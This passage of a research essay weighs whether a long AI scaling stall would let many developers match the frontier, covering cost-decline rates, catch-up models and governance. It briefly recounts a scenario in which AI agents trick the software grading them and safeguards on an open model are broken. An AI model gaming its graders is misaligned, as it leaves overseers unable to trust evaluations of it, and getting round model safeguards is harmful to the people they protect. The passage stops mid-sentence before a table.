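# Would a long stall in AI scaling spread frontier capability to many actors?

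## What is a scaling stall, and why would it spread AI capability?

A modern AI model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training adjusts those numbers until the model performs well, and inference means running the finished model to get answers or work from it. Both use computation. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps, that chips perform to train it. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast collection of writing. In post-training, the model attempts tasks, people or software grade the attempts, and the grades are used to adjust the weights further.

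For several years the most dependable way to get a better model was scaling, which means using more computation to train or run it. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, explains why this favoured a few rich companies. Researchers had found "scaling laws", which describe how a model's prediction error falls as data and compute grow. A company could therefore forecast roughly how good a model would be before paying for it, and so justify a large investment. The chips and electricity for such runs were scarce as well as expensive. Even OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had to change its structure to raise enough money for scaling. Its chief executive, Altman (2023), recalled in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the founders had not expected scaling to matter so much, and later realised that a nonprofit could not raise what they needed.

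The frontier consists of the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, released or not. A leader is a developer at the frontier. A follower reaches the same capability later, or with less money. The lag is the time between the leader and the follower reaching that capability.

Some developers publish their models' weights. Anyone with suitable hardware can then download, run and modify such an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take it back. A single release therefore gives the product of an expensive training run to people who could never have paid for one. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, where the developer can refuse requests and block people who misuse it.

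### Four kinds of stall

A scaling stall is a period of years in which the best available capability rises little or not at all. Four different events could cause one, and each would leave different parts of the industry running.

Spending might stop growing. Leaders would still train a large model every year, but no larger than the last. Researchers would keep finding better methods and chipmakers would keep improving chips, so the frontier would probably still advance slowly, and flat spending alone might produce a slowdown rather than a stall. There is little sign that spending is flattening. Revenue, which helps pay for compute, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025 across the frontier companies counted in Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, which leaves out Google's Gemini. It was growing at an eightfold annual rate in the part of 2026 he had seen.

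Scaling could also stall while funding continues, if more spending stopped improving models. When Caputo wrote, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were disappointed with their latest big pretraining runs, according to press reports. One suspected cause was a shortage of text. He cites an estimate that the world has around 300 trillion tokens (fragments of words) of text. Leading models were already training on around 15 trillion, which left room for only a few more rounds of scaling. In this kind of stall, companies would keep their chips, staff and budgets, and would work on making existing capability cheaper. Caputo expects that many more companies would then produce frontier models, because a bigger budget would no longer put anyone ahead. The slowdown he describes was not a full stall, though, because as pretraining gains seemed to shrink, companies found other gains in "reasoning"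 systems, which use more computation at inference. Capability would stop improving only if these alternatives stopped producing gains too.

Third, leaders might stop scaling because a law or treaty requires it, or because they judge that they should. More compute would still improve capability, but nobody under the rule could use it for that. The wording of the rule would determine what could continue. A ban on very large training runs, for example, would still allow research on methods and chip production, and everyone below the limit could keep catching up. Such a halt is hard to achieve. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that each company and each country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow everyone together.

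Finally, funding could collapse. The largest training runs, new data centres and many research jobs would then stop at about the same time. Installed chips, published methods and any weights already on the internet would remain. But a crash that stopped the leaders would also cut off funding for many of the firms that might have caught up with them, and it would slow the research that makes catching up cheaper. In this case, capability would spread mostly through copying and adapting existing models.

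So different kinds of stall have quite different consequences. Followers gain most when the frontier stops advancing but work on cutting costs continues, which happens when returns to compute run out or when a rule restricts only the leaders.

### The argument, step by step

The worry about a long stall runs as follows.

1. The frontier stops. For some years no developer, whatever its budget, produces a markedly better system. The present pace of progress is the main evidence on how likely this is.
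2. Matching the old frontier gets cheaper, because better methods and better chips lower the price of a fixed capability. Past training and inference costs bear on this, and so does the matter of who would pay for research during a stall.
3. Followers arrive. Firms, states and open-weight developers that could not afford the frontier when it stopped now reach it. The evidence here is the size of present lags, the usefulness of distillation (training one model on the outputs of a stronger one), and access to chips and skilled people.
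4. Progress later resumes. Somebody finds a new method, investors return, or a halt ends. How it resumes depends on what caused the stall, and on how much hardware stands ready for a new method to use at once (an overhang).
5. A dangerous system is then within reach of many. They all start from the same level, so the next advance is one step away for each of them. It matters how fast rivals have copied earlier breakthroughs, and whether the new step takes hardware that only a few own.
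6. Many developers are harder to govern than a few. Formal models of technology races bear on this, as does the record of laws and treaties that tried to restrain many parties at once.

The last step compares a crowded field, where many developers have roughly equal capability, with a concentrated race, where a few developers compete well ahead of everyone else.

A little arithmetic shows why the stall has to be long. Suppose that the frontier model cost *C* when progress stopped, that a follower can spend *B*, and that the cost of matching the model falls by a factor *r* every year. After *t* years the cost is *C*/*r*<sup>*t*</sup>, so the follower can afford it once

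*t* = ln(*C*/*B*) / ln *r*.

A follower with a hundredth of the leader's budget must wait a little over four years to afford the same capability if costs fall threefold a year, and more than six and a half if they only halve each year. These rates are invented for the example. The formula also assumes that the follower can get the better methods and that *r* stays constant when the leaders are no longer pushing the frontier. If the frontier keeps moving, the follower can still afford that capability on the same date, but the leaders have had at least four more years of progress by then. Falling costs spread old capability all the time, but that capability is still the best available only if there is a stall.

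The argument depends on all six steps holding. If each step had a four-in-five chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance that all six hold would be about one in four.

### Two earlier versions of the worry

Part of this reasoning appeared in OpenAI's 2023 statement of strategy. Altman distinguished possible futures by how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, which he defined as AI systems generally smarter than humans) would arrive and how fast more powerful successors would follow it, a process called takeoff. He wrote that many at OpenAI thought the safest combination was an early arrival and a slow takeoff, partly because "shorter timelines seem more amenable to coordination" and partly because an early arrival would leave a smaller overhang.

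He did not explain why coordination should be easier sooner. A footnote to the statement suggests part of the reason, which is that anyone building AGI would apparently need too much computing power to keep the effort hidden. If falling costs make such efforts easier to hide, and more laboratories and countries join in the meantime, an agreement that a few companies could reach early becomes harder to reach later. A stall is one way AGI could arrive later, but the inference fails if the same few companies stay ahead during the extra years.

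A commenter on the Alignment Forum, where the statement also appeared, accepted that short timelines can help coordination, but only for a company that is really trying to coordinate. The commenter thought that the release of ChatGPT had both shortened timelines and intensified the race, and suspected that the argument was a rationalisation of what OpenAI wanted to do anyway. That suspicion is fair, since the argument justifies a leading company in going faster, but it doesn't bear on the claim about numbers. OpenAI has since emphasised a different approach, and its *Built for broad benefit* calls for an international organisation that could, among other things, make it possible to slow frontier development when needed.

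*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, contains five scenarios. One of them, "Plateau", describes a stall caused by both exhausted returns and a loss of funding. High-quality text runs short, synthetic data proves costly and ineffective, and AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them instead of mastering their tasks. A trade war and disappointing results put investors off. By late 2026 progress has levelled out, while distillation produces versions of the best models that run on phones and laptops. Some companies publish the weights of older or smaller models, and local groups adapt them to their own languages and communities.

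The story then splits in two. In "A bright winter", the top company makes one last attempt at scaling, with five times more compute than any earlier public model, and the gains are modest. AI shares crash, start-ups fold, and only the biggest companies are well placed to survive. By 2029 AI is cheap, ordinary and everywhere. In "Decentralised mayhem", the same attempt succeeds. Rivals hire away the researchers who know how it worked, and four months later an open-weight developer has a comparable system. It releases the system with protections against malicious modification, but a research collective breaks them by December 2027. Automated hacking spreads, and major powers ignore it when the victims are their rivals. Governments ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP only after this has happened.

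Neither of CFG's endings, "Decentralised mayhem" and "A bright winter", contains all six steps. "Decentralised mayhem" loosely resembles them, but its plateau lasts only about a year, and the open-weight developer catches up by learning the leader's secrets, not through a long decline in costs. "A bright winter" has the long stall, but nothing dangerous follows and the number of serious developers, if anything, shrinks. People all over the world can use good models in that ending, but that doesn't mean they can build the next one. CFG chose its scenarios partly to provoke thought and offers them as material for testing policies, so they have no value as forecasts.

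### Progress in December 2026

AI progress is speeding up rather than stalling, at least where outsiders have been able to look closely. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic is one of the leading AI companies. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks examining internal data on training compute, staffing and the performance of released and unreleased models, and interviewing roughly 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, the baseline period given in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing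 returns that would prevent further acceleration.

The factor of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and drops to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included, which may be a better guide to the frontier as a whole. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. But even a factor of 1.1 means somewhat faster progress than before, and a stall would require a factor close to zero.

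METR was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration in AI progress, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to help from AI itself. This finding covers only the acceleration, so the underlying progress may still depend heavily on compute. Still, it suggests that flat spending alone would not stop the frontier from advancing while AI systems keep improving the research that produces their successors.

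The closest thing to a halt so far is very small. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and the model's alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). No incident prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company's current models stayed available and that more than 100 technical employees moved from frontier work to safety-related projects.

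The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect of a six-week wait. Writing for the group, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that it would delay dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which he thought a slight underestimate. The delay is so short because research and development continue while the big run is on hold. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the group's model to test another of Amodei's proposals, a 60-day wait before a company may use a new model for its own research. They also found a limited effect. Superintelligence would arrive about four months later, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

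Both estimates come from a single model of a process nobody has yet observed, so the exact figures deserve little trust. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If the leader alone stopped for longer than its lead, others would overtake it and the frontier would keep advancing. Lifland believes that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, and concludes that this probably requires an international agreement. A voluntary stall would therefore have to bind the close followers as well as the leaders, and more parties would have to agree to it if more developers were within a few months of the frontier.

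## Why does matching an old frontier get cheaper?

How long a follower must wait depends heavily on *r*, the factor by which the cost of matching a fixed model falls each year. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) attributed that fall to cheaper hardware and better algorithms. In one of their examples, training a program to label photographs in ImageNet, a standard test collection, with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

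### From money to performance

Their model has two conversions. A developer spends *i* dollars on training, and hardware turns the money into *b* operations of compute. Algorithms then turn the compute into a model with performance *p*. In symbols,

*b* = *f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*) and *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*b*), so *p* = *f*<sub>a</sub>(*f*<sub>h</sub>(*i*)).

Performance here means something researchers can measure directly, such as how well a model predicts the next word in a text. Capability means what the model can do as a result, such as solve coding problems. Capability can appear abruptly even while performance improves smoothly.

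Both conversions improve over time, because chips give more operations per dollar and new methods get more performance out of each operation. The investment needed for a given level of performance therefore falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect because it lets more developers reach that level. The performance available for a given budget also rises, which they call the performance effect. On a graph of performance against investment, the two effects describe the same shift of one curve, with the access effect measured to the left and the performance effect measured upwards.

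As a simplification, suppose a dollar buys *h* operations, and one operation with today's methods achieves as much as *a* operations did with older ones. Spending *i* dollars then yields *a* × *h* × *i* of effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. So *r* is the yearly growth factor of *h* multiplied by that of *a*. This assumes better methods help large and small runs equally, which may well be false.

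Pilz and colleagues describe three hypothetical developers and a "Capability X" that a model gains once its performance passes a certain level. One developer spends heavily to advance the frontier, one is a company with a moderate budget, and one is an individual. At the start, none of them can build a model with X. The big spender can after one round of efficiency gains, the company after two, and the individual after three. By then, the big spender and the company both have models that perform well above the level needed for X.

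The example keeps each developer's spending constant, gives all three the same improvements, and lets them use only models they trained themselves. Real leaders do better than in the example, partly because they keep increasing their spending. Frontier training costs are rising 3.5-fold a year, according to the *Trends in AI* dashboard from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Leaders also publish less than they once did. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. Followers, however, can download open weights instead of training their own models.

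### What could hold the leaders still?

In this model, the gains that let a follower match an old AI system also let the leaders build a better one. This is a puzzle for the argument about stalls, because costs can fall while the frontier stays flat only if something caps performance.

Pilz and colleagues describe two such caps. A model reaches a technical ceiling when it has extracted everything relevant from its training data that its design allows, so its error can't fall further. Hestness and colleagues (2017), whom they cite for this, saw it only in a toy experiment and suggested that most applications were far from it. A model reaches a practical ceiling when its performance can still improve but nobody would benefit. For example, a voice-controlled device that recognises a fixed list of commands gains nothing from better accuracy on rare words. Programs that read handwritten digits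 passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and progress since then has hardly mattered.

Near a ceiling, the performance effect weakens but the access effect continues, so smaller developers catch up. Steeply diminishing returns would also narrow the gap, but whether it ever closes depends on whether the relevant measure has a maximum. The examples of practical ceilings are narrow tasks where it is obvious when the job is done. That point is much harder to identify for a system that writes software or does scientific research.

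Of the possible causes of a stall, only exhausted returns amount to a ceiling in this sense, and only if better algorithms also stop improving the best models. Otherwise, leaders would use those algorithms to get ahead again. Flat spending is not a ceiling. If hardware improves 1.4-fold a year and algorithms 2.8-fold, a leader with a constant budget still has more than 900 times as much effective compute after five years.

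A legal limit on training compute has a similar weakness. *The Closing Window* (2026), on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, points out that efficiency gains eventually make it possible to train dangerous models with less compute than any fixed limit allows, so regulators would have to keep lowering the limit. Eventually, small clusters of chips that nobody monitors could also train such models. A compute limit therefore stops the frontier from advancing only if regulators keep tightening it, and doing so also restricts the followers who, according to the argument, would catch up.

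### How fast have costs fallen?

The rate of hardware improvement is fairly well measured. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* divides the combined computing power of the AI chips sold in each quarter by what buyers paid for them. Since 2023, a dollar has bought about 49% more computing power each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Performance per dollar rose very little until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The calculation uses the chips' rated peak speed and excludes the rest of the server. Still, *From AGI to ASI* (2026) gives almost the same rate, about 1.5-fold a year, as the average over six decades.

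Estimates for training algorithms are much less certain. The usual starting point is *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, which is the source of the 2.8-fold figure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year. Amodei, who presumably sees Anthropic's private numbers, guessed about fourfold in 2025, according to *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. The highest estimate, sixtyfold a year, comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which measures how quickly the least compute needed to reach various levels of capability fell. At that rate, the compute needed for an existing capability halves about every two months.

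That catch-up rate is what matters in a stall, but it is hard to measure. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Ho for Epoch AI, explains that such trends often rest on a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolated over a year, that gap implies a 5<sup>12</sup>, or roughly 240-million-fold, improvement in efficiency. More elaborate statistical models need their own assumptions. Ho's 2024 paper assumed that all laboratories were equally efficient at any given date, and Parker Whitfill argued that correcting this might make the estimated rate of progress as much as nine times slower.

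Ho's best guess is now that efficiency improves about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval from twofold to fiftyfold. As a simple check, he compares GPT-3 with OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20b, which used the same training compute but scores far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. This comparison implies a gain of two- to fivefold a year. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, also found that published estimates of efficiency progress differ by an order of magnitude.

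A follower who already has a model's weights pays only for inference, and the price of running old capability is falling quickly too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) multiplied the number of tokens models used on science, mathematics and programming tests by the lowest market price per token at the time. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the price of achieving a given score fell five- to tenfold a year. To isolate the part due to algorithms, the paper looked at open-weight models, which sell at thin margins because anyone can run them, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, which left a fall of about threefold a year. Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest and best models rose three- to eighteenfold a year, as they grew larger and reasoned at greater length.

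Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) gives the same rough range, five- to tenfold. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at a third of the total cost. But the trend may make small models look better than they are, because they often do better on benchmarks than in real use, and models below some size probably can't be good general agents.

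Prices also fall unevenly. On the science questions, the price of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. This may be because prices drop fastest soon after a capability first appears. If so, price declines early in a stall would be a poor guide to later ones.

### A billion-dollar model after five years

Suppose the frontier stops at a model that cost $1 billion to train. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) uses growth rates of 1.4-fold a year for hardware and 2.8-fold for algorithms. Together these would cut the training cost 3.92-fold a year, or about 926-fold over five years. The same model would then cost about $1.1 million to train, which a university department or a small company could afford. This calculation is the report's own and takes the hardware rate as given.

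With Ho's tenfold guess for algorithms and Epoch AI's 1.49-fold for hardware, the figure would be about $1,400. That is hard to believe, and it suggests we can't assume that a rate measured while the whole industry was expanding would continue in a stall. Ho doubts that inventions alone explain such rates. At tenfold a year, methods would have become a million times more efficient in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight Chinese model, yet the two designs are not that different.

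He thinks much of the gain comes from better training data, including data that larger models generate for smaller ones. The usual accounts treat this as an efficiency gain for the small model and leave out the cost of the large one. During a stall, a follower could still train on data from the old frontier model if the model's owner allows it or cannot prevent it.

### Would algorithms keep improving?

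The other explanation matters more for a stall. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looked for the inventions behind the 22,000-fold gain that Ho's 2024 paper had estimated for 2012 to 2023. The team took a small modern language model, swapped out one improvement at a time, and measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the improvements made training only 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the type of network that was standard before 2017. The total stayed below 100 even after the team added published estimates for improvements it had not tested.

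Much of the missing gain appeared when researchers changed the size of the runs. The Transformer, the design behind today's language models, beats the LSTM by a wider margin as compute grows. The advantage was about eightfold at one level of accuracy, 29-fold at a higher one, and about 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Extending the curves to 2023 compute levels gives a total gain of 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better division of compute between model size and training text contributes another factor of 3.7. Together they account for 88% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

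Progress of this sort depends on scale. From 2017 onwards, leaders kept raising their compute, and each increase got more out of an existing design. On a chart of efficiency against time, these gains can be mistaken for a steady stream of inventions. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this by imagining a series of ever larger modern Transformers, whose efficiency advantage grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM but does not grow when measured against an older kind of Transformer. If compute stopped growing, the gains that depend on scale would stop too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which better algorithms add to capability only as long as there is enough training compute to exploit them.

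Small training runs have gained much less from scale-dependent methods. For runs of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the total algorithmic gain from 2012 to 2023 was perhaps twentyfold. That is about 1.31-fold a year, slower than the 1.49-fold a year from hardware. Together they give 1.95-fold a year, and at that rate the billion-dollar model would still cost about $35 million after five years.

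The researcher Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2026), estimates that OpenAI spent about $43,000 training GPT-2 in 2019. He can now beat its score in three hours for about $73. Better hardware and methods together cut the cost about 600-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | Cost of the $1 billion model after five years | Years until it costs $10 million |
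|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware 1.49, algorithms 10 | 14.9-fold | $1,400 | 1.7 |
| Hardware 1.4, algorithms 2.8 | 3.92-fold | $1.1 million | 3.4 |
| Retraining GPT-2 | 2.5-fold | $10 million | 5.0 |
| Hardware 1.49, algorithms 1.31 | 1.95-fold | $35 million | 6.9 |

The 1.95-fold rate is not quite right for a follower, however. A run of 10<sup>16</sup> FLOP is tiny, costing about ten cents at the 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP per dollar that *Meek Models* assumes. The follower wants to match a very large old run, and the saving from a scale-dependent method depends on the size of the run it replaces. Another invention like the Transformer during the stall would therefore cut the price of matching the old frontier by far more than one would estimate from the small-scale figures.

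But such inventions are rare. Without the Transformer, the gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstruct for 2023 budgets shrinks to about tenfold over eleven years, or 1.2-fold a year. An invention of that size would help the leaders at least as much as the followers, so it would probably end the stall unless the leaders were already at a ceiling.

It is debatable how far to trust the finding. Ho's 2024 paper looked for scale-dependent progress in data from published models and found it negligible. In a later essay, he gives the new experiments considerable weight but objects that their conclusion relies on extrapolating from very small runs across about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues did no experiments on training data, and their study excludes post-training and everything after 2023. Ho notes that capability rose in the year before his essay without much growth in training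 compute, and he thinks better data explains this more easily.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Over that period, the compute needed for a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold among major developers and close to 8,000-fold when small developers were included. Small models therefore improved enormously on this measure, which reflects data and post-training as well as the methods Gundlach's team tested. At the frontier, however, compute explained 80–90% of performance. Mertens and colleagues conclude that frontier progress may slow significantly if compute stops growing as it has.

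*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the best score that developers could reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. On four of six tasks, limits fitted to older models still described newer ones well. The limit kept advancing only in mathematical reasoning. These results are hard to reconcile with a 50-fold saving in two years, and they suggest that gains for a fixed amount of compute vary considerably by task.

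Followers may not receive all of the gains. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress across the field produced a 7.5-fold gain over the period they studied, and that developers' own techniques contributed about as much to making small models efficient. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) accept in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* that keeping such techniques secret could substantially slow followers' gains.

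Further cost declines also depend on research, and each improvement tends to make the next one harder to find. Tadepalli notes that the field has already used up some of its easiest gains, such as deleting duplicated text from training data. He models AI research as a set of tasks, some of which AI can do. If AI gets cheaper to run but the share of tasks it can do stays the same, the tasks left to people eventually limit the pace of research. A stall in capability would keep that share roughly constant, so the help from AI that drives much of today's acceleration would stop growing. His model leaves out the compute that experiments need, which could limit progress even more.

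How much of that compute was available would depend on what caused the stall. Under a ban on large runs, researchers would struggle to recognise the next scale-dependent method, because it may show little or no advantage in the small tests they could still run. If algorithms stopped improving and only hardware kept improving, at 1.49-fold a year, the billion-dollar model would still cost about $136 million after five years.

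## Would cheaper training bring followers level with the leaders?

Cheaper training eventually lets a follower reach the old frontier, but the leader gets the same savings and may use them to move further ahead. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, a 2025 paper by MIT researchers, predicts that developers with small fixed budgets will almost catch up, even with leaders whose spending grows exponentially. *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, a July 2026 MIT paper with several of the same authors, shows that this prediction holds for some measures of performance but not others.

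### A gap that peaks and then closes

In *Meek Models*, Gundlach and colleagues measure performance by loss, the prediction error that scaling laws describe. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its loss is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With training compute *C* in FLOP, their scaling law is

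*L*(*C*) = 1070 *C*<sup>−0.155</sup> + 1.7.

The 1.7 is a floor, because human writing is partly unpredictable however much compute is used. The other term is the error that compute can still remove, and ten times more compute removes about 30% of it.

Two developers each start with $1,000, which buys 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP. The "meek" one spends $1,000 on every later model too. The leader multiplies its spending by 3.57 each year, which is the historical fivefold yearly growth in training compute divided by 1.4 for better hardware. Both get the 1.4-fold hardware gain and the 2.8-fold algorithmic gain, so effective compute grows 3.92-fold a year for the meek developer and 14-fold for the leader. After *t* years the difference in loss is

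gap = 1070 [(3.92<sup>*t*</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup>)<sup>−0.155</sup> − (14<sup>*t*</sup> × 10<sup>20</sup>)<sup>−0.155</sup>].

The formula gives these values:

| Years | Leader's budget | Meek developer's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | 2.55 | 2.55 | 0 |
| 3.3 | $70,000 | 2.12 | 1.92 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 1.80 | 1.71 | 0.09 |
| 15 | $200 billion | 1.74 | 1.70 | 0.03 |

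At first the leader's loss falls much faster. Later the leader has almost no removable error left, while the meek developer is still working through its own. The gap peaks at

*t* = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.92) / (0.155 × ln 3.57) ≈ 3.3 years.

The starting budget does not appear in this expression, but the exponent matters a lot. An exponent of 0.057, from an older scaling law, puts the peak at roughly ten years. Gundlach and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.093 in their own small training runs for a later study of where algorithmic progress came from. That exponent would put the peak at about five and a half years.

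Real spending has followed the leader's path fairly closely. *Meek Models* dates the $1,000 starting point to 2017, so year ten is 2027, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the computing cost of current frontier runs at about $500 million. The meek developer's path is harder to believe, because it implies that $1,000 in 2027 buys a model as good as the best of early 2022. Karpathy's $73 run has only just matched GPT-2, from 2019. $1,000 is about 14 times his budget, but the leaders' training compute, growing fivefold a year, rose 125-fold between 2019 and 2022. The shared rate of 3.92 is probably too high for very small runs.

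Gundlach and colleagues also tested what happens if the leader's spending stops growing after five years, and found that the loss gap hardly changes. With the values above, the gap at year ten would be 0.06 instead of 0.09.

### Running a model instead of training one

Most people do not want to train a model, so the paper has a second version for a user who pays a fixed price to run one, for example a cent per million tokens. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the size of the model this user can afford grows ninefold a year, based on the slowest available estimate of how fast inference prices are falling. A larger model also needs proportionally more training text, so the compute needed to train it well rises with the square of its size. When running costs fall tenfold, the user can afford a model that took a hundred times more compute to train. The gap closes much faster than in the training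 version, and it reaches zero once the user can afford the best existing model.

This version is about access to models, though, and the worry about a stall is mostly about who can build them.

The evidence fits the inference version better too. Gundlach and colleagues used leaderboard scores from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, to compare models priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens with the best model at any price. The gap on MMLU-Pro closed quickly. They had no training compute figures, so they used the number of parameters, a rough proxy that is public only for open models. By that measure, the gap between small and large models looked constant or even growing. Their theoretical model had also predicted that the gap would peak around 2027 for developers limited to seven billion parameters, but the widest gap in MMLU-Pro scores came in 2023–24. Gundlach and colleagues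 call the data inconclusive.

Even the encouraging result on MMLU-Pro is less informative than it looks, because scores are capped at 100%. Once the leaders approach that cap, followers who keep improving will narrow the gap in scores even if they remain just as far behind in ability.

### Bounded and unbounded measures

Fogelson and colleagues turned this point into a general result. They consider any measure *P* that changes smoothly with effective compute and never falls as compute rises. One developer's compute grows by a factor *a* each year and another's by a larger factor *b*, both above 1, from the same starting point *C*<sub>0</sub>. They call the measure "meek" if

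*P*(*b*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) − *P*(*a*<sup>*t*</sup>*C*<sub>0</sub>) → 0 as *t* grows,

for every choice of *a*, *b* and *C*<sub>0</sub>. Otherwise the measure is "mighty", and the leader keeps some advantage for good.

On any measure with a maximum, the gap between two developers shrinks toward zero, because both scores keep rising toward the same limit and neither can pass it. The same argument applies to loss, which has a floor, and the prediction in *Meek Models* follows from it.

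A measure without a maximum is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log *C*, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The theorem also requires the measure's growth relative to log log *C* to settle into a steady rise or fall. The logarithm of compute is *t* log *b* + log *C*<sub>0</sub> for the leader and *t* log *a* + log *C*<sub>0</sub> for the follower, and the ratio between them tends to log *b* / log *a*. Taking logarithms again turns that constant ratio into a constant difference. The gap between the two developers therefore approaches a fixed size if the measure equals log log *C*, closes if the measure grows more slowly, and widens every year if it grows as fast as log *C*.

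Hardly any useful measure without a maximum grows more slowly than log log *C*. If compute rose a billion billion billion-fold, from 10<sup>27</sup> to 10<sup>54</sup> FLOP, log log *C* would increase by only 17%. In practice, then, followers converge with the leaders on measures that have a maximum and fall behind on those that don't.

The same ability can often be measured on a scale with a ceiling and on one without. Accuracy on a test stops at 100%, but the number of "nines" of reliability (99%, 99.9%, 99.99%) has no upper limit. Fogelson and colleagues show that under the usual scaling law, the number of nines rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, so a leader whose compute grows faster than its followers' keeps widening its lead on this measure. Each halving of the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute. Whether the added reliability justifies that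 much compute depends on the job. It matters little for drafting emails but a great deal for software that makes millions of decisions without anyone checking them.

### One trend, two answers

The clearest example is METR's time horizon. METR times skilled people on a set of software tasks, then estimates the task length at which an AI system succeeds half the time. Task length has no maximum, unlike the success rate on tasks of a fixed length, which cannot exceed 100%.

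A simple formula connects the two. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, suppose that a task consists of many steps, that the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The number of steps it can complete with overall success rate *s* is then

*H* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, while one that is 99.9% accurate has the same chance of finishing 693 steps. The second model can therefore do tasks ten times as long, even though it scores less than one point higher on a test of single steps.

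Sinha and colleagues tested whether long tasks are hard even when each step is easy. They gave models a list of words, each with a number attached, then named one word per turn and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but larger models stayed accurate for many more turns. The formula's assumption of constant accuracy failed because models became more likely to make mistakes once they had made some. Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem. Of these, GPT-5 managed the most steps in a single turn, more than 2,100, while the runner-up, Claude 4 Sonnet, managed 432.

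Fogelson and colleagues applied the distinction to METR's trend. They start a leader and a meek developer at the level of GPT-4 in March 2023 and let the leader's task length double every seven months. With slightly different growth factors from those in *Meek Models*, the meek developer moves along the same path at 55% of the leader's speed. Their published constants give the following figures:

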